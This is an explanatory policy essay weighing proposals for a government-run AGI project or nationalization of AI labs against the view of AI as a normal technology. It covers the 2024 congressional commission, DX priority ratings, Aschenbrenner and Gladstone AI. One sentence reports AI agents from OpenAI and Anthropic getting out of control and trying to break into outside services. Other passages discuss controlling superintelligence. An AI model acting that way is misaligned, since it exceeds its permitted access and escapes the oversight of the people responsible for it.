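# Objections to a Manhattan Project or nationalization for AGI from the view of AI as a normal technology

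## The Manhattan Project, AGI and the idea of AI as a normal technology

The Manhattan Project was the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army took charge in 1942, and within three years the project had produced two types of working bomb. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a similar program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since then, people have used "Manhattan Project" and "nationalization", often interchangeably, for anything from large government contracts to state ownership of the companies that build AI.

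AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Definitions differ, which is partly why people disagree about a state project to build it.

### How the army got its bomb

Physicists had done most of the hard science behind the atomic bomb before the army got involved. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina make this point in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay written when calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common. They write that by 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission. The remaining work was mostly engineering. The project had to separate the rare uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction from the far more common one that does not, make plutonium in quantity, and find a way to detonate it, since the simple design used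 for uranium would not work. The project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. In July 1945, the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert showed everyone involved that they had succeeded.

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, but soldiers did little of the technical work. The University of California operated the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed. A team at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government owned the plants and their output but never took ownership of DuPont.

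The scientists had little say over how the bomb was used. In the Franck Report, a group of them at Chicago urged the government not to use it as a weapon of war and warned of an arms race. The United States still bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the army in 1947.

### Why critics reach for electricity instead

A bomb has one use, unlike what economists call a general-purpose technology, which most of the economy adopts, which keeps improving, and which prompts people to invent new products and ways of working that build on it. The light bulb mattered a great deal but doesn't meet that description, because it raised productivity growth while people were buying their first bulbs and the boost faded once the market was full. The electric dynamo does meet it, because factories and households kept finding new uses for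 the power it supplied.

Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with nuclear weapons. The grid began in private hands and grew piecemeal. People disagreed about its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work at large scale. Martin and Halina wrote six years before anyone named the normal-technology view, so they can be counted as agreeing with it only on this analogy.

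The phrase "AI as normal technology" comes from an essay of that title by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use it to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that AI will remain one under human control for the foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as one. In their view, this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, but think its large economic effects will take decades. They present all this as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

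In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk raised the natural objection that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan replied that he does expect a transformation of that size, but he denies that rising scores on capability charts mean it will arrive in a year or two.

### Three stages and three speeds

The prediction rests on distinguishing four stages that people usually lump together as "AI progress", each limited by something different. Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" to mean turning those methods into products and applications. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows.

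Invention depends on ideas and on compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods have advanced rapidly, but they doubt that progress grows in step with the volume of research, since AI researchers have tended to cluster around popular ideas and once sidelined neural networks for decades. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI.

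Innovation depends on real-world experience, which can take a long time to gain. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But that loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely let an unfinished car learn from unlimited crashes. The problem is milder in office work, but much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so a developer may have to repeat the learning process sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm.

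The speed of diffusion depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt, and the essay's main evidence for this is the economic historian Paul David's work on factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the electric dynamo had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Owners who electrified an existing factory gained little until they redesigned the building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, while it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. These figures are two years old and use may have grown since, so they are more useful for illustrating the difference between trying a tool and working with it than for measuring current use.

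A crash program is a government effort that concentrates money, people and legal priority on one technical goal under a deadline. It mostly speeds up invention. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, invention is the stage that holds a country back least.

This argument would not apply to a system that could do everything out of the box, so that nobody needed to develop applications, and they note that people often picture AGI this way. Their opponents think something like this is coming. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, beginning with slow diffusion and the speed limits on progress. The project also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. On this view, the history of the dynamo is a poor guide because AI could help reorganize the factory, which no dynamo could do.

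Evidence on current products does not settle how quickly AI will diffuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. That looks like slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Part of the barrier was therefore that users had to select the model from a menu, and a product change removed that step. The prediction that diffusion will take decades depends on a different kind of change, such as rebuilding the procedures of a hospital or a court.

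Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of the essay, saying that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. They compare the accident risks of civilian AI to those of nuclear power, which did not lead to an arms race, and acknowledge that nuclear weapons did. This omission matters because advocates of a state project argue largely from national security. The essay's argument has force against them to the extent that national power comes from the civilian economy. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries differ greatly in their capacity to diffuse innovations and that this difference shapes their power.

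### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The view's core claim since April 2025 has been that a long chain of causes runs from a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene all along it. The presentation has changed. In the guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They also divide the process into four stages instead of three, separating the time users need to learn a tool from the slower organizational and legal changes that often require collective action. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one example through the four stages: language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and finally extreme personalization.

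Narayanan and Kapoor have withdrawn their claim that cognitive bias explains why AI seems to be arriving faster than earlier technologies. They now concede that the feeling has a real cause. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, whereas computers were once so expensive that people didn't face that decision for years. The two still think this speeds up diffusion only slightly.

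The guide also separates two arguments that readers had taken together: that economic change will be slow, and that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. A person can accept either and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees about jobs but thinks the cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Because slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

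The two authors' larger change of position concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 they held that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie partly outside the laboratory. In a footnote they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved self-improvement. By July 2026 this caveat had moved from the footnote into the main text. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. These positions fit together a little awkwardly, because if the outside obstacles hold whatever happens in the laboratory, a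 discontinuity there should not threaten the framework much.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the view as four theses. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, expect human and organizational change to set the pace, want serious institutional reform, and favor many kinds of defense against AI's risks, with resilience at the center. They also say society needs better evidence on several topics, including the prospects of self-improvement.

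### From a contract to a single project

A government that wants more influence over AI can stop at several points short of running a laboratory.

The mildest step is a purchase contract. The state pays a company for a service or for research, and either side can in principle walk away. The state can still use the contract to put pressure on the company. *AI #156 Part 1*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept all legal uses of their systems. Anthropic, a leading developer, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to cancel its contract and also label the company a supply chain risk.

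A priority rating lets the government buy goods ahead of other customers, though it still has to pay for them. Under US defense allocation rules, suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and orders with the highest rating, DX, before all others. For AI, this would apply to chips, electrical equipment and data centers, and customers with lower-priority orders would wait longer.

Compulsion goes further, because the state gives orders about the company's conduct. The state can require reports or tests, demand a license before a release, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A minority stake instead gives the state influence as a shareholder. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which remained a private company. "Soft nationalization" is the usual name for state direction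 by such means without full ownership.

Nationalization proper begins when the state takes ownership of companies or their key assets, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947. For AI, those assets might be data centers or trained models. The furthest degree of state involvement is a single government-run project that pools researchers, compute and secrets under one plan. Such a project doesn't require nationalization. DuPont remained a private company while it worked on the Manhattan Project under Groves, so a person can consistently support a Manhattan Project for AGI and oppose nationalizing any company.

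The objections to state involvement hit different points on this scale.

| Objection | Aimed mainly at | Has little force against |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not a deliverable like the bomb | A single project, or contracts that pay for AGI itself | Contracts for existing services, minority stakes |
| No threshold gives the first to cross it a lasting lead | A single project, and any step the state justifies by a race | Contracts for ordinary government use |
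| Private developers can outspend the state | A single project, ownership | Priority ratings, compulsion |
| The state cannot hire the people it needs | A single project, ownership | Contracts, ratings and stakes, which leave staff where they are |
| A crash program draws effort away from adoption | Priority ratings, large research contracts, a single project | Minority stakes |
| State control and secrecy slow the spread of AI | Ownership, a single project, compulsion that restricts releases | Contracts for existing services |
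| A race to superintelligence is itself the danger | A single project built for speed | Compulsion, which some who hold this view want |

Although the commission calls its proposal a Manhattan Project, the concrete measures it recommends, contracts and a DX rating, are near the mild end of the range. The objection that the government cannot recruit AI researchers does not address these measures.

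In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. By that test, export controls on chips are modest and licensing of models is severe. An emergency order to a company that stays wholly private could count as more extraordinary than a government shareholding approved by Congress. In their April 2025 essay for the same institute, they call for state action, including safety regulation, worker training and a more reliable electricity grid, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They object there to policies that restrict control of powerful AI to a few people or organizations, as a secret state project would.

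## What the congressional commission recommended in 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a twelve-member body that Congress created in October 2000. Mike Kuiken, a member, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it came out of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with China. Congress approved both, but wanted someone to keep watch on China and on how the executive branch responded. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the members, and a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing. Every year the Commission sends Congress a report with recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. The Commission cannot fund a program, direct an agency or pass a law.

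All 12 members approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which lists the AGI program first among its 32 recommendations. Most of the other priorities concern trade and investment, and one is to repeal the normal trade relations that Congress was debating when it created the Commission. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional the week the report was released, calls the Commission well respected in Washington. It says the first recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up, but finds little else of note in the report.

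### The wording

The Commission asks Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different targets, because a system that matched a competent person at everything would meet the first but fall well short of the second, which many people would call superintelligence. An official could not use this definition to decide whether the program had finished its job.

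The Washington Times (2024), MeriTalk and Hyperdimensional all quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the official text has "surpass" in both the summary and the technology chapter. The difference in wording doesn't change the proposal. The Commission probably corrected an early version, since three outlets are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake independently.

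One of the two measures the Commission lists is "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". An agency can normally commit only funds that Congress has already appropriated, often a year at a time. Multiyear authority lets it sign one contract for several years of purchases, as the Pentagon does for some submarines and aircraft. If Congress later withholds the money, the agency usually owes the supplier a cancellation payment. A company deciding whether to build a data center can borrow more easily if it has such a contract.

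The other measure is an order to the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

### How a DX-rated order moves up the queue

The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules under the Defense Production Act. DO, the only other rating, ranks below DX, but DO orders still go ahead of unrated ones. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which defense programs get DX. The list has stayed short and includes programs such as nuclear missile submarines.

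Suppose the Pentagon signs a DX-rated contract with an AI company for computing services, and the company needs large electrical transformers for a new data center. The company must pass the rating on when it orders them. The transformer maker then has ten working days to accept or reject the order, and it can't use existing commercial or lower-rated work as a reason to reject it. If it can't deliver by the date in the order, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more than it would charge an ordinary customer for a comparable order. When it buys steel for the job, it passes the DX rating on to its supplier, so the priority applies down the supply chain.

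The AI company's order moves ahead of others only if the transformer maker can't meet all its delivery dates. The maker must then delay unrated orders and, where necessary, DO orders, even if that means giving the AI company a transformer that was nearly finished for a power company. The Defense Production Act protects the maker from having to pay damages for the delay. The rating changes who gets transformers first, but it doesn't increase the supply unless the extra certainty persuades someone to expand a factory.

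A DX rating would probably do less for AI than the Commission implies. All DX orders rank equally, so if the Pentagon rated the whole AI ecosystem, AI companies would compete for priority with each other and with the submarine program. The rules also have no legal force abroad. The Commission's own chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the advanced chips that Nvidia and other US companies design. A DX order could require Nvidia to give a government contractor priority for the chips it receives, but it could not require a factory in Taiwan to make more.

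### A Manhattan Project or subsidized procurement?

The Manhattan Project had a general in charge, government-owned plants and a weapon to deliver. The Commission names no budget, lead agency or end date for its version. It doesn't specify who would own the models, whether the research would be secret, whether rival companies would have to pool their work, or how anyone would control the system. The only official it gives a task is the secretary of defense, who would assign the rating.

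The USCC's AGI recommendation sets a very ambitious goal but includes only two purchasing tools. Other items in the same list of priorities are more detailed. The commission asks for a task force on export controls with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security adviser. It also asks for a new office to oversee investment in China, with a list of duties, and for an intelligence assessment within 180 days.

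The Commission's plan resembles the Manhattan Project in its use of private contractors and high priority ratings. In September 1942, Groves obtained authority to use AAA, the highest wartime priority rating and a forerunner of DX. But the Commission did not ask for the Manhattan Project's single chain of command or government-owned plants. Congress could do everything the Commission specifically asked for by giving long contracts and DX ratings to half a dozen competing companies.

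That would be subsidized procurement, because the Commission wants funding at a scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". This means paying companies to reach a goal, whether or not an agency has a use for the product yet, whereas an ordinary customer buys the services it needs at the market price. Still, the Commission says the two measures are only "among" the actions it recommends, so a Congress that wanted a single project under one director could cite the same recommendation in support.

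### The evidence of a race

The Commission proposed a race to AGI but made a weak case that China was racing too. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI".

The USCC's account of Chinese AI begins in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024, the premier announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. The Commission cites an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion, and a government target to raise national computing power by about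 half between 2023 and 2025.

All of this is evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but none of it is about AGI in particular. The USCC also found that China was having "mixed success". The United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models, and Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced processors. The Commission blamed some of China's difficulties on inefficiencies in its state-directed system, and quoted researchers who had found that most of the state's investment funds for strategic industries fall short of their goals. These findings are in tension with a request for Washington to concentrate money on one technical goal. But the Commission also credited Chinese state support with successes, including electric vehicle batteries and the atomic bomb that China tested in 1964.

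The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized this gap on the day the report was released. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its almost 800 pages, all in the passages that recommend building it. He read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy, since its target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030 was only a little more optimistic than commercial market forecasts. He compared the talk of a Chinese sprint to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US politicians and defense officials warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He also doubted that the commission knew the subject. For example, the report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which was never a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5.

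I would not put much weight on the wrong product name.

The Commission could be careless about OpenAI's products and still be right about China. A public plan from 2017 is also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. He argued that if the Commission had solid evidence, it should have included it in the report. The Commission may have had such evidence in classified form, since it received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex that outside readers can't check. On the public record, Lovely is right that the Commission documented a contest over chips, cloud computing and industry, and did not show that China was racing to AGI.

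Helberg's other argument to Reuters is stronger. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If that is true of AGI, the United States has a reason to build it first even if China isn't trying to. Advocates of a state project rely heavily on this reasoning.

Lovely doesn't hold the normal-technology view. He thinks AGI could be profoundly destabilizing, and he objected partly because the Commission wanted a race to build it with no plan for controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose concentrating AI in a few hands, but unlike him, they expect AI to change the world gradually.

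### What the Commission has recommended since

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, were still discussing the recommendation in February 2025, in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). By that November, AGI was no longer the commission's top recommendation. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists a new federal body for economic statecraft first. According to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), this body would merge offices that now handle export controls and sanctions in separate departments.

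By 2025, the Commission wanted a big technology program for quantum computing instead. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes it on the advantages of leading in quantum technology, with artificial intelligence added in parentheses. Its requests on robots were more conventional. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* lists an investigation into whether China is dumping robots at unfairly low prices, work on international standards and tighter export controls.

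Ngor Luong testified to the Commission in 2024 as an outside researcher and later joined it as a policy analyst. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and compares it with a Chinese term she translates as "general AI". Translators often render the term as "artificial general intelligence", but she explains that in Chinese documents it means broadly capable AI and doesn't equate such systems with human intelligence. Someone who reads Chinese policy in translation could therefore mistake plans for better factory software for a race to AGI.

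Luong argues that Beijing expects to win through widespread use of AI, not through a single breakthrough model. In a press release, the USCC endorsed her conclusion that the two countries have fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution went further in April 2026, telling a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If he and Luong are right, Helberg's claim of a race was wrong, at least about the Chinese government. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If it has adapted to a shortage, a better supply of chips might change its aims.

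The Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026, with Schriver now chair and Kuiken vice chair. One chapter covers China's use of data, and another covers its attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, describes two that deal directly with AI. Under one, Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, would need independent security reviews and time-limited permits before being used in critical infrastructure, national security work or services that handle sensitive personal data. Under the other, companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales won't crowd out US needs for chip production and AI capacity.

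The proposed chip export rule and the DX rating are both meant to keep American buyers from waiting behind less important customers. But the export rule would favor all American buyers over Chinese ones, while a DX rating would favor one government program over everyone else, including American hospitals and power companies.

Radio Free Asia mentions no AGI program. A news summary can leave things out, but it would be strange for an article that leads with AI to omit a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. Most likely, the Commission has quietly dropped the idea without ever withdrawing it.

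Congress does not appear to have passed any law that creates the program or orders a DX rating for AI, though the secretary of defense can assign the rating without such a law. Some in Congress have meanwhile become worried about Chinese AI models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative that those businesses would choose to use.

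## The case for a government-run AGI project

The Commission asked for a race to AGI without arguing at length that the state should run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made that argument five months earlier, in a 165-page essay series published in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted at the time that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and that it will be a decisive weapon. He concludes that the government must take charge because he thinks no company can protect such a weapon from spies or should have command of it.

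### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want one. In his account, AI keeps improving until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Along the way there is a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems on its own. Someone may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

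He offers two precedents for such a sudden change. Around the start of March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and in 1941 American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

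Both cases show that Washington can neglect a problem and then move very fast, but not that it will do so over AI. Something like the frightening demonstration has already happened. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in August 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gotten out of control and tried to break into outside services. A group of House Democrats asked the heads of both companies for an explanation and called for hearings, which falls far short of appropriating trillions. But Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

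He thinks the army might end up employing the researchers, but he expects a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He points out that this would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear program does, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. So he forecasts a single national project, but probably not nationalization.

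Aschenbrenner both predicts a government AGI project and recommends one, but a project could be inevitable and still be a mistake. He connects the two by arguing that if the project is coming anyway, it should start early, so that officials have a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working organization. This argument should persuade only people who already agree that nobody can stop the project. His other reasons for recommending it don't depend on the prediction.

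### Why Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge

The first reason is military. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, because a country that had it could invent new weapons, hack its enemies' systems and perhaps send swarms of stealthy drones to destroy their nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year.

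A rival could get a model without doing the research by stealing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could stop Chinese intelligence from taking them once China made the theft its top priority. To protect the weights, he would subject researchers to extreme vetting and constant monitoring, have them work in rooms built for classified material, and limit their freedom to leave. The state would guard the data centers. In his view, security alone is in some sense reason enough for the project.

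The risk of theft is probably Aschenbrenner's best argument, but it doesn't show that a single project is necessary. Defense contractors already vet their staff and handle secrets under government rules while remaining separate, competing companies. If theft is the problem, the government could impose similar rules on each AI company without merging any of them. Aschenbrenner has two other reasons for a single project.

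One concerns who would command superintelligence. He compares a chief executive who controls it to one who controls the nuclear arsenal, and thinks such a person might be able to overthrow the government. Employees couldn't stop this by refusing to help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments have courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

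But automation would weaken the government's checks too. A general's refusal would matter little if AI could carry out the order without him. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for accountable command, since the vice president and most of Congress didn't know about it. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner's other reason is safety. Companies racing each other can't easily stop to check whether a new system is under control, whereas a single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to do so. He says regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, but rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something much closer to the slower case. If they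 are right, Aschenbrenner has little reason to prefer a project to regulation.

He expects AI companies to sell civilian products once the world has stabilized, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He doesn't want the state to keep civilian uses for itself, but he doesn't say how long stabilization would take. He describes himself as a big believer in the private sector and isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse.

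### Gladstone AI's plan and Altman's remark

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could work in practice. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Because US agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, the Harrises think the Chinese military might learn of a breakthrough in California before the Pentagon does. On this view, the United States has no lead over China until it secures the labs.

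Some of their evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. But they rely heavily on unnamed insiders for the claim about every lab. One researcher told them about a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. The joke is good evidence that staff were worried, but much weaker evidence of what China had stolen.

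In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data center that they value at $2 billion. A former special forces operator who went with them thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and a company could install those without a national project.

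Harris and Harris want the government to slow down China's AI program and protect American labs from theft, and to push toward superintelligence only once the labs are secure. Everyone they asked agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American project, but they think China is already about as committed as it could be. Their main evidence for that commitment is an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. Like the Commission's evidence, this is not enough to show a race to superintelligence.

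Harris and Harris want a national project, but they don't want officials to run it day to day. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, thought officials would do that badly. The Department of Energy would probably supervise, and would closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The AI companies would do the technical work. Private investors would keep funding more capable models in return for some of the proceeds, while the government would pay for much of the research on control. Harris and Harris doubt the government could afford the whole project, because the largest cloud companies were forecast to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

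This division of labor makes their plan less open to objections about money or staff than a government laboratory would be. They also worry more than Aschenbrenner about what the government might do with its power. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history, and they want officials to be able to halt the project, or to decide never to build superintelligence if they probably couldn't control it.

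The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, also asked for "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. Around the start of March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project. According to Futurism, he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

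Altman was answering questions on X while OpenAI renegotiated its terms with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he also said the government's dispute with Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". Casey Newton, a host of the *Hard Fork* podcast, thought he opposed nationalization, at least for now. Altman's hedged remark, made during a negotiation, is weak support for a state project, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as one that only outsiders hold.

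Futurism also quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who warned that AI companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military. Like Aschenbrenner, he was making a prediction, but his doesn't require superintelligence, only anger from voters and the Pentagon.

### The case from the left

The left-wing argument also starts from jobs and profits. By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half the stock of the big AI companies and hold it in a public fund. The fund would give the public a say in AI and pass some of the profits to the workers AI affects most. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump was interested in state holdings as well.

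Some socialists want government ownership to go beyond half. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the magazine Jacobin, argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Jacobin also published the opposite view in *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that the purpose of AI is to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change that.

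In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for full nationalization and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit the company because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Ackerman isn't sure whether to believe such warnings. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he doesn't trust their owners at all.

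Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). France paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, but Ackerman would pay the AI companies' owners nothing. He considers this a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to settle it in the government's favor. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because directing a company under that act differs from taking it over, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

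Ackerman's doubt about the danger also weakens his own case for seizing the labs. If he thinks they are building a weapon of mass destruction, he shares Aschenbrenner's main premise. If they are exaggerating to attract investors, inspection and prosecution would make more sense than seizing companies whose product is weaker than advertised. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but seizure under a defense law could easily bring the two closer.

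In an August 2026 essay for The Guardian, which InternetUA summarized, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies prove financially unviable. They expect trouble because a leading model costs a great deal to train and may be out of date within months. They also point to Chinese developers, which offer cheap or free open-weight models that may be only months behind. As the differences between models shrink, the labs find it harder to charge high prices.

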